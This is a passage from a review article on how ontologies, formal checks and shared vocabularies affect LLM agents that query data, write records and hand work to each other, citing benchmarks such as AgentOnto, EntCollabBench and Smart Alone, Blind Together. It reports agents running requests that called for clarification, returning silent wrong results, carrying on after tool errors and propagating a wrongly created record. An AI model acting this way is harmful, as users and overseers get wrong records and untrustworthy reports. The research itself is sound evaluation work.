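The evaluation used 606 requests about world development statistics and American air quality. AgentOnto handled 87.5 per cent correctly, averaged over the two subjects, while the best competing system, DIN-SQL, managed 55.0 per cent with the same language model. Much of AgentOnto's lead came from withholding answers when appropriate. DIN-SQL ran 279 of the 282 development requests, although 76 of the 282 called for a clarification or a refusal. At least 73 of its 157 errors on that subject therefore came from running requests it should not have run.

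A second comparison is more informative about the ontology because it held both the ontology and the model fixed. When the model had the ontology in its prompt and wrote the query itself, it handled 51.4 per cent of requests correctly, and 50.9 per cent of the results it returned were silent semantic errors. With AgentOnto's planning, checking and compiling, accuracy was 95.9 per cent and the silent error rate was 5.5 per cent. Since the same ontology was sufficient for nearly all the requests, missing definitions can explain few of the failures in the first condition. In the rest, the model either did not apply the definitions it had or wrote faulty SQL, but the results do not show how often each happened.

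Pan and colleagues did not test the system with only the plan check removed, so its share of the improvement is unknown. They did not remove parts of the ontology either, but they did compare their construction method with others. Accuracy was 16 to 22 per cent with two methods that produce definitions without database mappings, and about 15 per cent with one that produces only mappings. The first two also produced poor definitions, so the lack of mappings may not be the main reason for their low scores.

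AgentOnto still got 24 of the 606 requests wrong in the fixed-ontology test. The reported rates imply that all 24 errors were silent, meaning that the plan passed the check, ran, and returned a result.

AgentOnto also tests every change to its ontology. When someone confirms that an entry is wrong, the system edits a copy and runs correction tests, which must give the new answer, and retention tests, which must still give their earlier answers. If any test fails, the old ontology stays in use. Across 22 such changes, AgentOnto passed all the tests, while a system that only added the feedback to later prompts applied 89.7 per cent of the corrections. Even with the ontology unchanged, the model failed to reproduce 7 of 29 earlier correct answers, so a single failed retention test may reflect the model's inconsistency rather than a bad edit.

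A consumer goods manufacturer that uses AgentOnto found a gap of this kind. The system passed 20 of 24 test tasks at first, and all 24 after someone added a missing rule for calculating total share across price segments. At the same company, the share of calculations that returned a non-empty result rose from 84 to 100 per cent, but this figure is less informative because a calculation with a silent semantic error also returns a non-empty result.

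### Other tests of structured queries

A structured plan does not guarantee good results. *SemPlan* (Teixeira, 2026) compared four designs on 1,200 requests to a fictional company's database. The full collection of requests is half in English and half in Brazilian Portuguese. All four designs used GPT-5.6-luna with little reasoning.

| Design | Correct | Ended in an error | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
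| Model writes SQL | 22.3% | 31.0% | 21.4% |
| Model calls fixed analysis tools | 22.6% | 62.3% | 1.8% |
| Model fills in a structured request and software writes the SQL | 25.7% | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, with clarification and a record of the conversation | 24.3% | 64.1% | 0.2% |

The third design, which resembles AgentOnto's, did best, but it beat plain SQL by only about three points. Its strict formats mostly turned the model's mistakes into error messages. An error message is safer than a wrong answer because the user can see that something failed, but few companies would keep a system that fails on three requests in five. The fourth design was meant to handle ambiguity better, but it decided correctly whether to ask for clarification in only 8 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 27 per cent for the third. The two structured designs cost about half as much per request as the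 other two.

China Unicom, a Chinese telecoms company, had better results with an ontology of its own business. In *UniDataAgent*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their ontology-based agent answered 38 of 40 real business questions correctly, compared with 29 for a system that retrieved company documents. Most of the difference came from 18 questions that required a complete comparison of regions or a combination of several metrics, where the agent got all 18 right and the other system got 11.

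On the 22 questions that depended mainly on choosing the right metric, population, period or category, the scores were close, at 20 to 18. Both of the agent's errors were in this group. A concept mismatch would matter most on these questions, so the ontology seems to have helped more with completeness than with interpretation, though 22 questions are too few to be sure.

### Tools that refuse invalid writes

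All these systems only read data. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to writing data. A language model turned an ontology's rules into a set of tools, and an agent could create or change records only through them. The agent had to read 30 chemistry papers on making metal–organic polyhedra, a class of cage-like molecules, and record the procedures in a knowledge graph.

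In one example, a paper states that a mixture was "heated at 120 C". The agent calls the temperature tool with the value 120 and the unit "C". The tool rejects the call because the ontology does not allow that unit, and returns the two permitted units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent tries again with "degree Celsius", and the tool creates the record. If the agent had chosen "kelvin" and kept the value 120, the call would also have passed the unit check, and the record would have put the mixture at −153 °C.

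Only the ontology's rules about types, relations and permitted values become code that can be enforced this way. Explanations in ordinary language, such as what counts as a separate step in a procedure, go into the agent's prompt as guidance. The boundaries of a category often depend on these explanations, as they do in Gruber's Ontolingua, and in those cases the model still has to use its own judgement.

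The finished records had an F1 score of 0.83 against the researchers' own annotations. When Zhou and colleagues disabled the validation checks and their error messages, the score for procedure steps fell from 0.84 to 0.57, mainly because the records were incomplete or badly numbered. Scores for the other three kinds of record hardly changed.

The tools could not prevent two kinds of error. The agent failed to record 282 of 675 chemicals, and the tools can only check writes that the agent attempts. Of the 6,414 items the agent recorded, 999 did not match the annotations, although they had entered the graph through the tools. Processing cost $3.35 per paper, after a one-off $5.70 to generate the tools and prompts. The researchers have not yet tested what happens when the ontology changes.

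### OaK: limiting what an agent can name or compute

*Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes OaK (short for "ontology-as-a-kernel"), which limits the agent to a schema and a fixed set of functions for the whole task. The schema lists the kinds of things the agent can refer to, and the functions are the only calculations it can run. The agent has no other access to the data.

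In OaK, a language model drafts a schema and functions from training examples. A logical reasoner checks the schema for contradictions, the agent attempts some tasks, and a judge model reviews the failures and proposes repairs. After at most five rounds, OaK freezes the schema and functions and applies them to new tasks.

With DeepSeek-v4-flash, OaK averaged 78 per cent on customer-management tasks for firms that sell to businesses and 75 per cent for firms that sell to consumers. The next-best method, which reuses procedures from past successes, scored 66 and 67 per cent. On multi-day travel plans OaK's lead was smaller, 55.9 to 51.5 per cent, and over 40 per cent of its plans still broke at least one requirement. Giving the agent the graph without the functions lowered the results on every benchmark, so the shared vocabulary alone does not account for the gain. OaK's functions search, filter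 and calculate but do not change records, so the tests did not measure how well such limits would prevent misexecutions.

### What passes the check

A formal check can catch a wrong type (as in the insurance query), a relation that the ontology does not contain, or a broken rule (as with the unit "C"). It cannot catch a wrong choice that has the right type, or a query or tool call that breaks an unwritten rule.

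*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) illustrates the first limit with questions about Dublin. In its small example ontology, only people have birth dates and no city is a person. When the question is when Dublin was founded, an agent queries Dublin's birth date, and the check flags the query. When the question is who founded Dublin, the agent queries the people whose birthplace is Dublin. This query passes because people have birthplaces and Dublin is a place, and it returns a list of people born there. The check misses the error because it compares the query only with the ontology, not with the question.

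An early version of OaK's schema for travel plans shows the second limit. It recorded each hotel's price and room type but not its minimum stay or maximum occupancy, so the agent could book a family of five into a room for two. The reasoner reported no error, because a missing property does not create a contradiction. The judge model found the gap by examining failed plans. Adding the two properties did not fix the problem, because the function that listed suitable hotels did not filter by them. A second repair added the filters.

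Orzechowski and colleagues planted errors in correct queries to UniProt, a public protein database, to measure which errors checks catch. They tested checks against UniProt's published ontology and against one that software derived from patterns in the data.

| Query | Returned nothing | Flagged using published ontology | Flagged using data-derived ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
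| Category, relation or value of the wrong type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% |
| Different value of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Change of meaning, such as a different way of counting | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct query | 0% | 15.0% | 9.7% |

Queries containing the errors that the ontologies caught well mostly returned nothing, so a program could have found those errors by checking for empty results. The data-derived ontology also had an advantage in catching wrong-type errors, because the researchers planted them using the same data patterns from which the ontology was derived.

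Real agents make different mistakes. Only 2.5 per cent of the wrong answers from seven models came with an empty result. The published ontology flagged 18.9 per cent of the wrong answers and 16.8 per cent of the correct ones, so a flag was little help in telling wrong answers from correct ones. Giving the agent the specific error message and asking it to try again fixed 28 per cent of the flagged wrong answers, or about 5 per cent of all wrong answers. It also made 1 per cent of the flagged correct answers wrong.

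Two people then classified a sample of wrong answers that no check had flagged. They agreed on the cause of 41, of which 21 followed the wrong path through the data and 13 used the wrong filter or scope. The billing agent that filters on account status instead of recent payments makes the second kind of error.

A language model acting as a judge can catch some of these errors by reading the question along with the query. It identified all 41 changes of meaning it examined. But when agents acted on the judge's objections to real answers, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In those tests, the judge and the agent were the same model, so the judge may have interpreted words the same way as the agent.

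### Valid requests refused, and faulty ontologies trusted

The data-analysis checks flag correct queries when the ontology does not match the data. In the Dublin example, a correct query for the city's population fails because the data contains a population property that the ontology does not declare. Two people examined 32 false alarms and agreed that 17 came from undeclared terms and 11 from treating a missing statement as false.

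Published ontologies can also contradict their own data. UniProt's ontology declares that one property holds decimal numbers, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers. In a private knowledge graph that Orzechowski and colleagues also examined, 94 per cent of the facts used identifiers other than the ontology's, and an expert needed three hours to align the two. Such mismatches may help explain why the 2024 query rules worked with an ontology written for the insurance benchmark but flagged most answers on UniProt, both right and wrong.

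An ontology derived from the data raises fewer false alarms but misses most wrong answers. On real answers, it flagged 3.5 per cent of the correct ones and 8.2 per cent of the wrong ones. It allows any pattern that occurs at least five times, so it would accept a data-entry mistake that staff had made five times.

A language model can write an ontology cheaply, but the quality varies. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each of its UniProt ontologies for less than a dollar, but three drafts from the same summary of the data flagged 1.2, 6.3 and 29.4 per cent of correct queries. China Unicom's method, which included expert review of uncertain or important decisions, took a few hours for 27 tables, compared with about a week by hand. Before using a draft, a company could test each one on old queries that its staff know are correct, where every flag is a false alarm.

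The harm from a false alarm depends on the action being checked. When a check against the published ontology flagged a UniProt query, the retry typically used about 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds. If a tool refuses a valid refund and the agent cannot find an accepted alternative, the customer goes without the money until a person steps in.

These checks also do not replace someone who knows the business. The check based on the published ontology caught 14 percentage points fewer wrong answers when agents had that same ontology in their prompts than when they had the data-derived one. An agent that follows an ontology closely will tend to pass a check based on it, even where the ontology is wrong. AgentOnto's tests of its own ontology rely on the company's documents, so they would not reveal the problem with annual subscribers unless a document mentioned it.

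## Teams of agents: sharing terms without sharing meanings

A formal check compares one agent's query with one ontology. When several agents divide a task, each also has to interpret what the others write, and two agents can use the same term for different sets of records. Multi-agent systems had this problem long before language models, and their designers first dealt with it by labeling each message with the ontology its terms came from.

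### Naming the ontology in a message

KQML is a language from the 1990s for messages between programs. According to lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), each message starts with a verb, such as "tell" or "ask-if", that gives its purpose. A second language, KIF, expresses the content, and the agents have to agree on the terms they use in it. The research programme behind KQML therefore also worked on common ontologies, with tools such as Gruber's Ontolingua.

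The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an international standards body, later defined a similar language. Its standard, FIPA (2002), defines 13 message fields. In the invented message below, an agent uses nine of them to ask a billing agent to waive a fee.

| Field | Value | What it tells the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| performative | request | The sender wants something done |
| sender | sales-agent | Who is asking |
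| receiver | billing-agent | Who should act |
| content | waive(service-fee, active-customer) | What to do |
| language | Prolog | How to parse the content |
| ontology | company-billing | Where to find the definitions of its terms |
| protocol | fipa-request | Which sequence of replies to follow |
| conversation-id | sales-agent-417 | Which conversation this belongs to |
| reply-by | 5 p.m. today | When the sender wants an answer |

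Only the first field is required. If the billing agent does not have the "company-billing" ontology, it can reply that it did not understand the message, which is safer than guessing what "active customer" means.

A receiver that has the ontology can still misread the message. The field contains only a name, so it does not show whether the billing agent applies the 90-day rule or which version of the ontology it uses. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a platform where one agent could use version 1 of a hierarchy of factory stations while another used version 2. Agents could also call the same place "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". The paper reports these gaps from testing the platform but does not count the resulting errors.

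Under FIPA's 2002 standard, the receiver interprets a message's content, and may interpret referring expressions differently from the sender. In a sample message from Cover Pages' *RDF Vocabularies as Content Language Within FIPA ACL* (1998), one agent informs another of "weather ( today, raining )". An ontology can define rain, but agents in Tokyo and London may still disagree about which day "today" is. The message also specifies no ontology, which the standard allows when all the agents already know which one applies.

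FIPA proposed an "ontology agent" that stores the relations between different agents' ontologies. According to the tutorial *FIPA Ontologies*, this agent does not have to work out those relations itself, so someone has to supply them. The matching contests show how many errors automatic methods make at this task.

### Repairing a mapping through use

Agents can also learn what another agent's terms mean from how a conversation goes. Atencia and Schorlemmer (2008) give the example of the Spanish word "remate", which has many senses but means "winning bid" at one point in an auction.

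Atencia and Schorlemmer later developed this idea in *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment*. In their example, a customer's agent uses the word "accommodation" and a travel agency's agent uses "hotel". At the start of the conversation, the agency's agent expects a request for either a flight or a hotel, so it matches the unknown word to one of these at random. If the conversation reaches an end that both agents recognise, the agency's agent becomes more likely to make the same match next time.

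In simulations with five artificial conversation plans, the agents needed at most 256 conversations to reach about an 80 per cent chance of completing one. But agents can complete a conversation even when the match is wrong. For example, a customer who wanted a hotel might complete the procedure for booking a flight. Atencia and Schorlemmer suggest that a stricter test could also consider whether the agents later keep their commitments.

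*First experiments in cultural alignment repair (extended version)* (Euzenat, 2014) uses a simpler game in which agents can see when they have made a mistake. The objects are black or white, small or large, and triangular or square. One agent sorts them by colour and size, the other by size and shape. Neither knows the other's definitions, and they start with random correspondences, such as "small = black".

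1. The colour agent picks a small black triangle and asks the shape agent for its category. The answer is "small triangle".
2. The colour agent applies "small = black" and concludes that the object is black. It is, so the exchange succeeds and the wrong correspondence survives.
3. In a later round, the colour agent picks a small white triangle and gets the same answer. The correspondence again gives "black", but the colour agent can see that the object is white, so the exchange fails.
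4. The colour agent repairs the correspondence. It can delete it, or keep the half that the failure did not disprove, "every black thing is small". That is also false, and a large black object can expose it when the agents swap roles.

In *Interaction-Based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation* (2017), Euzenat repeated the experiment with a corrected list of right answers and new repair methods. The table shows averages for four agents over 10,000 rounds. Precision and recall cover everything that follows logically from the correspondences. Because wrong correspondences can imply right ones, even a random starting list can have high recall.

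| Method | Successful exchanges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random correspondences, no repair | 24% | 11% | 89% |
| Delete faulty correspondences | 99% | 100% | 7% |
| Replace them with weaker ones | 99% | 86% | 48% |
| Replace them and add new guesses | 96% | 71% | 76% |
| The same, with some less specific answers | 96% | 100% | 71% |

Deleting correspondences makes almost every exchange succeed because hardly any are left that could be wrong. Those that remain only match the top category of one ontology, "everything", with the top category of another. An answer this vague still counts as a success in the game.

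The third row shows that agents can communicate almost perfectly with a partly wrong mapping. Suppose one correspondence places all black things under "large", while two more specific ones correctly place small black things under "small" and large black things under "large". The agents always use the most specific correspondence available, so they never use the wrong one and never discover the error. Euzenat calls this shadowing. Similarly, the driving network could make the right decisions with the wrong concepts.

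To expose shadowed errors, Euzenat had the agents sometimes skip the most specific correspondence and use a more general one. This brought precision to 100 per cent, though the mapping was still incomplete. (The bibliography of Euzenat's research group, mOeX (2024), lists an erratum to the 2017 paper, so some details may need correction.)

Letting agents learn from mistakes would be expensive for a company. In the 2014 experiments, four agents made 48 failed exchanges when they deleted faulty correspondences and 228 when they also added weaker ones. With six agents, the last failure came in round 16,957. A failure has no consequences in the game, but in a billing department it could be a wrong refund. The colour agent could also see that the triangle was white, but a billing agent that waives the wrong customer's fee may receive no sign of an error.

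### EntCollabBench: handing over work between departments

Language-model agents can hand over work in ordinary sentences, without FIPA's formal fields. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in EntCollabBench, a simulated company with 11 agents working in IT, human resources, customer service, shared services, engineering and an approval centre. Each agent has its own memory and can use only the tools its role allows, so it has to ask another agent to do any work that needs other tools.

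The benchmark has 300 tasks. In 200 of them, agents change records, for example by updating an incident, revising a help article and inviting people to a meeting. In the other 100, finance, legal and procurement agents decide whether requests comply with policies drawn from the software company GitLab's handbook and EU data-protection law. Sixty of the 300 tasks have several stages, and failing one stage means failing all the later ones.

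Yu and colleagues tested 12 models in May 2026. The five best overall completed these shares of tasks:

| Model | Record changes, one stage | Record changes, several stages | Approvals, one stage | Approvals, several stages | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61% | 50% | 79% | 25% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53% | 45% | 80% | 30% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 50% | 79% | 35% | 53% |
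| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 45% | 64% | 35% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 5% | 68% | 30% | 42% |

In the three-stage tasks that changed records, teams got the first stage right 77.3 per cent of the time, the first two 61.4 per cent and all three 24.5 per cent. Teams that got the first two stages right therefore completed the third only 40 per cent of the time. The final stage often involved email, calendars and help articles, and small errors in any of these could make the whole task fail.

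The agent responsible for help articles passed 64 per cent of the time when a task started with it, but only 46 per cent when the task started with another agent. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, but Yu and colleagues also found many faulty handovers. Some agents never handed the work over, or left out the text of the article. One asked another agent to edit a file in a branch (a separate copy of a software project) that did not exist yet. These failures can happen even when agents agree on what terms mean, because the receiver lacks the work or something needed to do it.

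A mistake about identity can also spread from one agent to the next. In one task, a team had to update incident INC_051. An agent searched for it with a tool that expects an incident number, but INC_051 was an ID in a different format. The search found nothing, so the agent created a new incident, INC_101. Other agents then updated the related personnel case, linked the help article and sent the emails, all referring to the new incident.

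EntCollabBench's tools have defined parameters and use the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Microsoft also adopted for Fabric IQ. Agents still filled in plausible but wrong values. GPT-5.4 entered "alice@techcorp.com" as a calendar's name when the task specified "alice-primary", then carried on after the tool returned an error. In other runs, agents used the wrong parameter name when linking a help article to an incident, so the software used its default and recorded the article as a "suggested" solution instead of an "applied" one. A shared protocol lets agents call each other's software, but in these runs it did not ensure that they supplied the right values. Yu and colleagues do not report how common each kind of error was.

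### Testing whether two agents use a term alike

A complete handover can still fail if the receiver understands a word differently from the sender. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example from a power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer at risk of a cascading failure but cannot yet take a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a surge in demand.

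Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose testing for such differences in advance. Two agents judge whether a term such as "high-risk" applies to each of a set of cases. The test counts how often one says yes and the other no, then calculates an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction. If the agents never contradict each other in k cases, the limit is:

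u = z² / (k + z²)

For 95 per cent confidence, z is about 1.645, so a company would need at least 52 cases without a contradiction to show that two agents contradict each other at most 5 per cent of the time. For important decisions, the agents then use only terms that pass this test.

Schoenegger and colleagues tried this with two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained to moderate online content in different ways. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Restricting the agents to the two terms that passed reduced disagreement from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent on 50 new cases. But a moderation team would lose much of its vocabulary without "harmful" and the other failed terms, so it would also need to repair them.

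In the proposed repair, the agent that has given less definite answers about a term adopts the other agent's meaning. In a company, the ontology's definition would be a better standard, because the more decisive agent may be the one that ignores the 90-day rule. The test measures only agreement, so two agents that both treat every open account as an active customer would pass.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies how meaning changes as a chain of agents turns a product report into an advertisement. GPT-5 compared each advertisement with the original report and found widespread changes of meaning. The paper suggests this happened because later agents could not see the report. The agents also had instructions to be creative and none to preserve the meaning, so an agent passing on a refund request might change less. Neither this experiment nor the previous one measures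 how often ordinary business agents disagree about their company's terms.

### Agreement between copies of one model

Agents built on the same model should disagree less about what words mean, because they start with the same learned concepts. This should help when they divide a task, but make them worse at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose two agents each misread "active customer" 20 per cent of the time. If one selects the accounts and the other writes to the customers, the task fails when either misreads the term. That happens 36 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 20 per cent if they always make the same errors. If the second agent instead reviews the first one's selection, a mistake gets through when both misread the term. That happens 4 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with identical ones.

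*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses the same arithmetic and measures how often copies of a model make the same mistake about a teammate. The tasks included assigning work and playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents had to infer, for example, which tasks a teammate wanted or how it used hints. The table covers teammates the models had some evidence about.

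| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy misreads a teammate | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies misread the teammate | 16% | 9% |
| All three, if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

When one copy of Opus 5.5 was wrong, the other two were both wrong in 9 of 11 cases (about 82 per cent). For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 50 per cent. Opus 5.5, the better model, made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were common to all three copies.

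These figures also show how little unanimous agreement adds. For every 100 teammates, three copies of Opus 5.5 make 33 errors in total. The nine teammates whom all three misread account for 27 of these, and the other six errors are spread over three to six teammates. That leaves 85 to 88 teammates whom all three read correctly. If copies that are all wrong also give the same wrong answer, then at least this share of unanimous answers is wrong:

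9 / (9 + 88) ≈ 9.3%

At most 9.6 per cent of unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 11 per cent of a single copy's answers. If the copies' errors were independent, the figure for unanimous answers would be about 0.2 per cent. Agreement between copies is therefore very weak evidence of a correct reading.

The shared model may not be the only cause. Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder form of the same pattern in people, who were presumably also misled by some of the evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three different models to decide how real events had turned out, and found that their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. It attributes many of the shared errors to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading search results. If a company's documents use "active customer" loosely, switching to another model will not correct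 the documents.

A different model may still help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they share a developer or architecture, or if they are more accurate. But adding more models does not guarantee a better result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent.

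Letting agents discuss a question can make their agreement even less informative. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents' successes and failures were often more correlated when they debated or worked in a chain than when they answered separately. A company that wants a second opinion should collect it before the agents see each other's answers.

None of these experiments tests whether agents on a team misread a company's own terms in the same way. The closest evidence is Wu and Xiao's finding that two separate models made many of the same errors on redefined words when they lacked the definitions.

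Agreement among reviewers is more reliable when they can check the work against other information. EntCollabBench's success rates come from a majority vote among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which matched human judgements in 97 of 100 sampled cases. For tasks that changed records, these judges saw the expected steps, the agents' actions and the database changes. In the billing case, a reviewing agent would need the 90-day definition and the payment records as well as the first agent's list of accounts.
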